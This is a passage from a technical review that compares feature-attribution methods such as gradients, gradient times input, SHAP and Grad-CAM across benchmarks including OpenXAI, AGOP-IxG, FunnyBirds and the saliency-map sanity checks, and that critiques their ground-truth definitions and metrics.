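| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.006 | −0.053 |
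| Pima (diabetes) | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

Gradient times input does well only on the synthetic table. Its columns are normally distributed, so most values probably lie near the middle of their range, and multiplying by them barely changes the order of the coefficients. Real columns are often skewed, with many values near zero.

The benchmark also includes a removal test called "prediction gap on important features" (PGI). It adds random noise to the highest-scored columns, leaves the others unchanged and measures the average change in the predicted probability. A larger change counts as better. On HELOC with logistic regression, the gradient scored 0.076, gradient times input 0.046 and the random control 0.039.

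### Why the gradient could not lose

The perfect correlations follow from defining the truth as the model's coefficients. As in the experiment by Potyka and colleagues, the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients $w_i$ times a common factor, so it always ranks the columns in the same order as the truth. In the earlier example $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the correct answer under this definition is (3, 1), and gradient times input gets the order wrong. If the designers had defined the truth as each column's contribution relative to zero, the correct answer would have been (0.3, 2), and the gradient would have gotten the order wrong instead.

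Integrated Gradients got a perfect score because Agarwal, Ley and colleagues ran it without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. Without that step, it returns the average gradient along the path, which in a logistic regression is again the coefficients times a common factor. In its usual form, with the multiplication and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients would rank the columns of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and it would have scored 0.291 on HELOC.

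SHAP scores low for a similar reason. In the benchmark's published settings, SHAP replaces an absent column with zero. In a linear model, the Shapley value relative to zero is $w_i x_i$, the same as gradient times input. The logistic curve and random sampling make the two differ slightly. Because the benchmark scales each column from 0 to 1, zero is the column's lowest value. Both methods therefore measure contributions relative to an imaginary applicant with the lowest value in every column, which is seldom a useful comparison.

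PGI gives the gradient a similar guarantee. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the column's range. For ages from 20 to 80, that is six years. If $T$ is the set of numeric columns that receive noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the weighted sum inside the logistic regression changes on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{i\in T} w_i\varepsilon_i\Big| = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in T} w_i^2}$$

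This is largest when $T$ contains the columns with the largest coefficients, which the gradient ranks highest. The probability always rises with the weighted sum, so the same choice also produces the largest change in probability. No method can beat the gradient on this test when the columns are numeric. A test that set a single column to zero would change the weighted sum by $w_i x_i$, and no method could beat gradient times input on that test, for the same reason.

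The results for logistic regression therefore confirm that the software computes gradients correctly and that gradient and gradient-times-input attributions measure different things. They provide no evidence about which method works better on a complicated model.

### OpenXAI with neural networks

The results for neural networks are more informative, because a network's slope at one row does not have to predict its response to noise of this size. A network has no coefficients to serve as the truth, so Agarwal, Ley and colleagues reported only removal tests and stability. The PGI scores, where higher is better, were:

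| Table | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| German Credit | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| HELOC | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
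| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Pima | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Framingham | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.047 |

The gradient was within 0.003 of the best score on seven of the eight tables. This supports the claim for sensitivity, but LIME scored within 0.001 of the gradient on every table, so the gradient's advantage over LIME here is speed. In the published settings, LIME adds Gaussian noise to the row and does not bin numeric columns, which is close to the conditions under which LIME and SmoothGrad provably agree.

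Gradient times input did worse than the gradient on seven tabular datasets. On Adult Income, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, it did barely better than random scores.

German Credit was the exception, with both gradient times input and SHAP doing better than the gradient. This table has 20 columns, or 60 when each category gets its own column. PGI flips the values in discrete columns instead of adding noise to them. The gradient at a row may poorly predict the effect of such a large change, but that doesn't explain why contribution methods should do better.

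These networks may also be easy to explain. On most of the real tables, they were at most three percentage points more accurate than the logistic regressions, and on COMPAS they were slightly less accurate (85.0% against 85.4%). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a neighbourhood, yet its PGI never differed from the plain gradient's by more than 0.001. Both results suggest that the networks are close to linear around a typical row. Plain gradients could do worse on tables that require a more nonlinear model.

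### Conflicting results on the leaderboard

The public leaderboard on the OpenXAI website shows different results. For the German Credit network, it lists a PGI of 0.45 for gradient times input and 0.39 for the gradient. These figures come from the first version of the paper, published in June 2022, in which gradient times input tied with or beat the gradient on all six networks.

| Network | First version: gradient | First version: gradient times input | Revised: gradient | Revised: gradient times input |
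|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| HELOC | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.046 |
| Adult Income | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Synthetic | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.254 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.079 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.063 |

The revised figures are more believable, because the first version contains results that cannot be right for the methods as described. In a logistic regression, SmoothGrad averages the same coefficients multiplied by different positive factors, so it must rank the columns in the same order as the gradient and get the same PGI. In the first version, the two scored 0.177 and 0.131 on HELOC, and the random control scored 0.130. The gap must come from how the code handled the scores. In the revised version the two methods agree, for example at 0.058 each on COMPAS. The gradient also scored far below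 the random control on the Adult Income network in the first version, at 0.29 against 0.46.

The leaderboard appears to contain copying errors of its own. For HELOC with logistic regression, it swaps PGI with its counterpart for unimportant columns, where lower is better, so SmoothGrad, which had the best score, appears to have the worst. For German Credit with logistic regression, it lists a rank correlation of 0.890 between gradient times input and the true attribution. All eight faithfulness figures in that row are identical to those for the synthetic table, and the first version of the paper gives 0.063 for German Credit. A reader relying on the leaderboard could conclude that gradient times input is among the best methods for tables, but the revised results show it near the bottom on most of them.

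### Stability and group differences

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues also measured stability. They made small changes to a row, kept only those that didn't change the predicted class, and divided the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the row. The score is the logarithm of the largest ratio, averaged over rows, so a lower score means more stable attributions.

On HELOC with logistic regression, the gradient and gradient times input both scored 2.75, and Integrated Gradients scored 1.25. SmoothGrad scored 10.00, close to LIME's 9.86 and SHAP's 9.68. On the COMPAS network, SmoothGrad scored 17.33, worse than random scores at 13.11, while the gradient scored 4.68. SmoothGrad also did worse than random scores on the Adult Income and synthetic networks.

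SmoothGrad's poor score is surprising because the method is meant to smooth the gradient. The likely cause is random sampling, since only the three methods with poor scores draw random samples. If SmoothGrad draws new noise each time, its attributions differ slightly even for two identical rows, and dividing this difference by a very small change in the row produces a large ratio. Reusing the same noise for every row would remove much of the difference. The proof that SmoothGrad is stable applies when it uses enough samples.

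A few extreme rows may also dominate the averages. SmoothGrad scored 31.27 on the synthetic network, with a standard error of 1.00. The logarithm of an average would have a standard error of about 1 if a single row accounted for almost the entire average.

In the first version, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the HELOC network, with a score of −3.11 against 4.06 for the gradient (lower is more stable). In the revised version, it was one of the least stable, with 10.96 against 3.53 for the gradient. Both versions used the same table and the same six methods, so the difference came from changes in the benchmark's procedure.

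The benchmark also measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. In the first version, gradient times input had the smallest gaps between groups for logistic regressions on German Credit and Adult Income. A small gap is weak evidence of quality, since explanations can be equally poor for both groups.

### A benchmark based on contribution

Gradient times input measures contribution, so OpenXAI's definition of ground truth puts it at a disadvantage. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses a definition that should suit it better. Its benchmark has three synthetic tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. A formula computes a score for each class from a few of the columns, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The other columns don't affect the label.

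In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of five columns. A column's true attribution is the absolute value of its weight for that class times its value's difference from the column average. The sparse nonlinear task uses formulas such as $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, and the interaction task uses products of columns, such as $x_0x_1 + x_2$. For these two tasks, the true attribution is gradient times input computed on the formula itself. Katakam standardised the columns, so the zero baseline implicit in gradient times input is the column average.

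Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on each task, repeated everything with four random seeds and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the truth:

| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.559 | 0.521 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
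| Interaction | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.230 | 0.432 | 0.431 |

Gradient times input performed worse than SHAP on all three tasks and worse than LIME on the linear one. Integrated Gradients, with 50 steps, was barely better than gradient times input on the nonlinear tasks. Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds for 1,000 rows, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP, so it may be the practical choice where every prediction needs an immediate explanation. The benchmark did not include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad.

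AGOP-IxG, the method with the highest correlations, is Katakam's own proposal. It combines the gradients of all training rows into a matrix of the directions in which the network's output usually changes, and discards the weakest directions. It then multiplies the gradient of the row being explained by this matrix and by the row's distance from the average. It is therefore a filtered form of gradient times input. Katakam did not tune any of the methods, but the benchmark may still suit AGOP-IxG better than an outsider's would, because Katakam designed both.

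### How far the contribution benchmark can be trusted

The ground truth in this benchmark describes the formulas that generated the data, and the trained network may work differently. On the nonlinear tasks, the ground truth is gradient times input computed on the formulas, so gradient times input on the network would have been perfect if the network's class scores had matched the formulas. Its correlation of 0.400 therefore reflects the difference between the network and the formulas. SHAP may correlate better because it averages away the network's local irregularities, which would bring it closer to the formulas without making it more faithful to the network.

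There is good reason to expect such irregularities, because the networks classified every training row correctly on the two nonlinear tasks, even though random noise had determined some of the labels. To do that, a network must memorise individual rows, and it may use the irrelevant columns to do so. In the sparse nonlinear task, gradient times input placed 46% of its total score on irrelevant columns, and SHAP placed 41%. Katakam counts all of this as error, but some of it may correctly describe an overfitted network. Katakam excluded misclassified test rows because the model may have used different features there, but a network can also use irrelevant columns on rows it classifies correctly.

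Even a perfect classifier could fail to match this ground truth. Suppose a column has a weight of 2 for all three classes. Raising its value raises all three class scores equally and never changes which is highest, so the classifier can ignore the column. The benchmark would still give the column a large true attribution, because it uses only the weight for one class. The labels contain no information that would let a network recover that attribution.

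The rank correlation in the linear task also depends almost entirely on whether a method separates relevant columns from irrelevant ones. Fifteen of the 20 columns have a true attribution of zero, so they tie. A method that gives them small but unequal scores can reach a correlation of at most 0.76, even with the five relevant columns in perfect order. If it ranked those five highest but in random order, its correlation would still average 0.74. This may explain how LIME reached 0.696 even though it estimates slopes and the true attributions are contributions.

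The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that gradient times input describes networks badly. It is better evidence that someone who wants to know which columns drive the real-world outcome, and has only a trained network to examine, may get a more accurate list from SHAP than from gradient times input.

### Retraining on two real tables

Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real tables, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. For each method, Katakam ranked the columns by their average attribution over all training rows, or over a sample of 500 for LIME. Katakam then replaced the top-ranked columns with their average values, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. The score is the area under the accuracy curve as the share of replaced columns grows from 0 to 50%. A lower score is better, because replacing important columns should reduce accuracy.

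| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

Gradient times input ranked second of five methods on Adult Income and last on Credit Card Default, but all the differences were below 0.01. Katakam concludes that no method dominates.

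The test had little power to separate the methods. On Adult Income, removing the top 5% to 10% of columns slightly raised accuracy for every method except LIME, from 81.5% to about 82%, which suggests that other columns carry much of the same information. On Credit Card Default, the network started at 77.4% accuracy, slightly below the roughly 78% it would have achieved by always predicting "no default". Removing columns that contribute so little to accuracy cannot reveal much about which of them matter. The test also scores only the averaged ranking, so two methods could disagree about every person and still get the same score.

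### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) choose a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that it computes a known rule and they know what it relies on. The approach resembles the small tests programmers write for single functions. They point out that OpenXAI's synthetic table also has known weights, but an imperfectly trained model may not follow them. Their package contains seven generators for tabular data, two for images and one for text, and covers methods such as gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP.

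Several of the rules show where gradients should succeed or fail. The simplest network outputs a weighted sum of the columns, so the gradient and gradient times input are both exact for it.

Another rule is $\max(0, x - 100)$, which stays at zero until $x$ reaches 100 and then rises. At $x = 100.001$ the output is 0.001, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives 100.001, about 100,000 times the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the correct 0.001. Just below 100, gradient times input gives 0, so a tiny change in $x$ can change the attribution by about 100.

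In a third network, some columns add the same amount to every logit, and Lee and colleagues expect a perfect method to assign those columns no attribution. The same method can pass or fail this test depending on whether the programmer differentiates a probability or a single logit.

Tests like these can prove that a method fails in a particular situation, but they cannot show how often that situation arises in trained networks. They can also expose software errors. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular library implements one of the methods, so benchmark rankings can reflect a method's implementation as well as its mathematical definition.

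### Differences between datasets and metrics

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, even for the same method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations on many models of nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. On California house prices, it reports faithfulness scores of 0.626 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME, where random attributions would score about 0. On wine quality, the scores are 0.290 and 0.313. SHAP's score differs by 0.336 between the two datasets, while SHAP and LIME differ by at most 0.085 on the same dataset. A gradient method that scores 0.5 on one dataset could therefore be better or worse than SHAP with a score of 0.6 on another.

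*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which alters features and measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the resulting changes in the prediction match the features' attribution scores. Setting columns to a baseline favours gradient times input, which measures contribution, while making equal small changes favours the gradient, which measures sensitivity. Two studies can therefore use the same named metric with different settings and rank the two methods in opposite orders.

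### Categorical columns

Five of the eight OpenXAI tables contain discrete columns. A network can't take a word such as "car" as input, so programmers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. The network then has a gradient for each of these columns, but a small change to their values produces a row that can't occur, such as a loan that is 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for education.

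The scores also depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights a model uses. Suppose a loan's purpose is encoded in three columns, exactly one of which is always 1, and a model adds 2 to an applicant's score for a car loan, 5 for an education loan and 0 for home repairs. For a car loan, the gradient is (2, 5, 0), so education gets the highest score even though the loan is for a car. Gradient times input gives (2, 0, 0). Subtracting 2 from all three weights and adding 2 to the model's constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gradient becomes (0, 3, −2) and gradient times input becomes (0, 0, 0). Whether the loan's purpose ranks above or below income therefore depends on which of the two equivalent models training produced.

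Differences between categories do not have this problem. Changing the loan from car to education adds 3 in both versions, and in a linear model the difference between the two gradients equals this effect exactly. In a nonlinear network that difference is only an estimate, but running the model on the altered row gives the true effect and takes little compute.

Gradient times input also works poorly for columns where zero is a meaningful value, because multiplying by zero always gives an attribution of 0. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which should affect a prediction of heart disease more than almost any other value. In another of their examples, a client's age group determines how much salary counts towards a credit score. If "young" is coded as 0, gradient times input gives age an attribution of 0 for young clients, even when being young changes the prediction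 a great deal.

### Tree models

The claim does not cover tree-based models, the most common models for tabular data. BEExAI's documentation page *Benchmark* describes a tabular benchmark that uses datasets from *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, a study which found that tree-based models tend to predict better than neural networks on such data. The results of Katakam and OpenXAI cover only neural networks and logistic regressions.

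A decision tree compares a column with a threshold, so its output changes in jumps. Suppose a tree rejects applicants with an income below $40,000, and one applicant earns $39,500. The gradient for income is 0, and so is gradient times input, although another $500 would reverse the decision. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, also gives 0 because the gradient is 0 on both sides of the threshold.

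There are two ways to get something like a gradient from a tree model. An analyst can fit a smooth model to its predictions and differentiate the smooth model, as Baehrens and colleagues did with their iris classifier, but the scores then describe the smooth model. The analyst can also change a column by a fixed amount and measure how the tree model's output changes. This describes the tree model itself, but the result depends on the amount. In the example, a step of 400 dollars has no effect and a step of 600 dollars changes the decision.

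SHAP has a clear advantage for tree models because the TreeSHAP algorithm computes their exact Shapley values in a reasonable time, whereas SHAP has to approximate these values for most other models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, calls tabular models the strongest fit for SHAP and describes LIME and a sampling version of SHAP as competitive for tabular models that are not trees.

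An exact Shapley value still depends on how the method fills in absent columns. The interventional version takes values from other rows regardless of the columns that are present, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given those columns. Suppose a model uses only income, and rent rises with income. The interventional version gives rent a score of zero because changing rent never affects the output, but the conditional version gives rent part of the credit because rent helps predict income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version as the default, with the conditional one as a supplement when columns have a meaningful structural connection.

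## Controlled tests on images: planted evidence and randomised models

Lee and colleagues could choose the weights of their small tabular networks by hand, but nobody can do that for the millions of weights in an image classifier. Researchers who want a known answer on images use one of two other designs. In the first, they arrange the images, labels or network connections so that some regions must matter or cannot matter, then check whether the attributions match. In the second, they destroy what the network has learned by randomising its weights or training it on shuffled labels. An attribution that hardly changes after that cannot depend on what the network had learned.

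The plain gradient passes most of these tests, although Grad-CAM often does better on tests that give graded scores. The results for gradient times input are mixed, and few of the tests include SmoothGrad.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting 100,000 images covered every pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, but slightly raised the scene network's accuracy, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

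Yang and Kim used this difference in three tests:

- The first compares the two networks on the same image. The object should get a higher average score from the object network than from the scene network.
- The second uses only the scene network and compares an image with and without the object. The object should get a lower score than the scenery it covers.
- The third adds a dog whose pixels Yang and Kim had adjusted until the network's outputs barely changed. The average score of that region should change by less than 10%.

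Grad-CAM was the best attribution method on the first test, followed by SmoothGrad. The plain gradient did poorly there, but it and Grad-CAM were the best methods on the second and third tests. On the third, most of the other methods gave the dog a much higher score in over 80% of images, even though the dog had almost no effect on the output. Yang and Kim blame the failures of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on multiplying by the input, because a visible dog changes the input whether or not it changes the output.

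The third test is weaker evidence than the second. A map of random noise would pass it, because its average over thousands of pixels hardly varies, but would score only about 50% on the second. The third test may also penalise correct contributions, because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. If half of a dog's pixels add 3 to the output and the other half subtract 3, the output stays the same, but a map of the positive scores still highlights the dog.

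A further experiment varied how many scene classes contained dogs. When only bamboo forests did, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes did, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked this decline in its importance, while those of the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input changed much less. So although the gradient was good at avoiding false alarms, it was poor at showing how much a feature's importance had changed.

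### Grids of disconnected images

A related test arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and asks for the attribution of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the correct cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. However, this "grid pointing game" does not guarantee that the network uses only the correct cell. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the output for the first dog's breed.

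In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this ambiguity with a version called DiFull. They ran each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification layers, so the other three photographs could not affect its output. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight every object of a class whether or not the output depends on it.

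Gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all scored almost perfectly on DiFull. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over the whole feature map before using them as weights. RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and records the model's outputs, also gave scores to photographs that could not affect the output.

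The gradient succeeds here by definition, because a pixel with no connection to the output has a derivative of zero, even in a network with random weights. DiFull also doesn't check how a method distributes attribution within the correct cell, so a method could fill that cell with noise and still get a perfect score. When pixels are connected to the output, the gradient can highlight the wrong region. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found that it highlighted a patch that carried no information about the label.

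### Comparing methods at the same layer

The order of the methods is reversed on the ordinary grid. Grad-CAM placed most of its attribution in the correct cell, while the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients placed positive scores outside it almost as often as inside.

This comparison is uneven because Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while the gradient methods normally explain the whole network. By that layer, the network has turned the pixels into a small map of higher-level features. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM, and much of the apparent difference between the methods disappeared. The first study used two convolutional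 networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same trend in seven.

The plain gradient did not catch up in the same way. In five of the seven networks, the layer after the last convolution averages over all positions. Every position then has the same gradient, so the gradient map scores every cell equally. Gradient times input can still distinguish between cells, because it multiplies that constant gradient by the strength of the features at each position.

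The result removes one argument for preferring Grad-CAM to gradient times input, but it does not show that pixel-level maps are as good. At the last layer, gradient times input gives a coarse map and leaves most of the network unexplained. When used to score each pixel, it still gives a noisy map that locates objects poorly.

Rao and colleagues found that blurring the finished pixel map greatly improved the localisation of gradient times input on VGG19. Blurring can help because, in a ReLU network, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output, apart from the effect of the biases. Summing the scores over a neighbourhood therefore estimates how much that neighbourhood contributed, and the noise partly cancels out. Blurring brought no systematic improvement on ResNet152, or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest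 that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves much of the information into the biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

They also compared blurring with SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of each image. They applied SmoothGrad to gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but not to the plain gradient. With 15 copies per image and the best noise level they could find, SmoothGrad located the correct cell less well than blurring did, except when applied to gradient times input on ResNet18.

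One version of LRP beat every other method on the ordinary grid, at all depths. However, Rao and colleagues could make this version move nearly all its attribution to the disconnected photographs by adding two units to a DiFull network whose effects cancelled out, leaving all the network's outputs unchanged. The gradient methods cannot fail in this way, because their scores depend only on the function the network computes. This is an advantage over LRP, although LRP located objects better in the networks as trained.

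### Birds with removable parts

DiFull tests only whether a region can affect the output, but Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, also measured how much each region mattered. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each species with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure a part's importance, they deleted it, rendered the scene again and recorded how far the model's output fell. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data so that incomplete birds would be familiar inputs.

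Hesse and colleagues added up the attribution within each part and measured three qualities. Completeness is whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. Correctness is whether it ranks the parts by their effect on the output. Contrastivity is whether explanations for two different classes highlight the parts belonging to each. The overall score is the average of the three. They report correctness as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between a part's attribution and the effect of removing it, so a correctness of 0.55 means a correlation of 0.10. The table converts the correctness scores back into correlations. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other two models are convolutional networks.

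| Method | Overall: VGG16 | Overall: ResNet-50 | Overall: ViT-B/16 | Correlation: VGG16 | Correlation: ResNet-50 | Correlation: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

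Gradient times input had the lowest overall score on two of the networks and the second lowest on the third. On the vision transformer, its ranking of the parts was almost unrelated to their effects. It trailed Integrated Gradients by 0.16 to 0.25 in overall score. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the score of gradient times input changed by at most 0.04 when Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time.

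This is strong evidence against gradient times input, because the correct answer here is a contribution, which should suit the method. The match is imperfect, since removing a beak reveals the background instead of setting the beak's pixels to zero. But Integrated Gradients also compares pixels with a fixed baseline and did much better.

The weakness of gradient times input seems to come partly from the network's biases. The study also tested a ResNet-50 without biases, in which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Gradient times input scored 0.79 overall on this network, compared with 0.64 on the ordinary ResNet-50. The bias-free network was almost as accurate, at 99% against 100%, so a developer who is free to remove the biases can avoid much of the weakness.

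The study did not include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. Its ranking also varied by network, with RISE well ahead of gradient times input on VGG16 but slightly behind it on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were concerned that an attractive map might depend mainly on the image. An edge detector, for example, outlines a bird without using any classifier, and its output can look much like a saliency map.

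In their first test, they randomised the weights of a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the attribution after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and images of clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what a handwritten 3 looks like, so its attributions should differ from those of a properly trained one.

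The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad changed markedly in both tests, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that its map of a bird turned into a noisy outline rather than pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues trace such outlines to convolution. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a uniform area but different at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random.

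The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

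### Why the image stays visible after multiplication

The split result arises because gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Randomising the network changes the gradient but not the value, so if the signs are ignored, dark pixels keep low scores and bright pixels tend to keep high ones.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, roughly like a handwritten digit, and the gradients before and after randomisation are unrelated random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. If signs are ignored, the two gradient-times-input maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both are zero at every black pixel and positive at every white one. The expected correlation is 0 if signs are kept, and for the plain gradient it is 0 whether or not they are kept.

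A high similarity when signs are ignored therefore shows that a viewer can easily mistake the image for evidence about the network, but it does not prove that gradient times input does not depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours reduces this risk, but the outline of the image remains visible.

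### Objections to the randomisation tests

Some of the failures may come from how researchers prepared the maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. The same argument applies to gradient times input, whose signed correlation also fell to zero.

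The choice of task can also decide the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so a faithful method could highlight it both before and after training. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a different part of the image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

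On these tasks, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from maps from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld judged this by eye on example images, so the experiment cannot rank the two methods. It does show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, and that its failure in the original test depended partly on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how researchers draw the random weights.

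Binder and colleagues object to the similarity measure as well. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum, which counts as the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good score may come from noise rather than faithfulness.

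Random weights in the upper layers also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some regions than to others, and random weights above them seldom reverse that order. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit. If one of two equally large groups of inputs is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output. In a ResNet-34, they found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated. A faithful attribution should then stay similar too, so the method whose attributions change most is not necessarily the best.

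They also compared the methods with a removal test, which ranked them differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scored patches with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. The removal test may have a bias of its own, since blurring destroys edges and guided backpropagation tends to highlight them. Neither ranking is therefore enough to establish which method is most faithful.

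### Recent use of the randomisation tests

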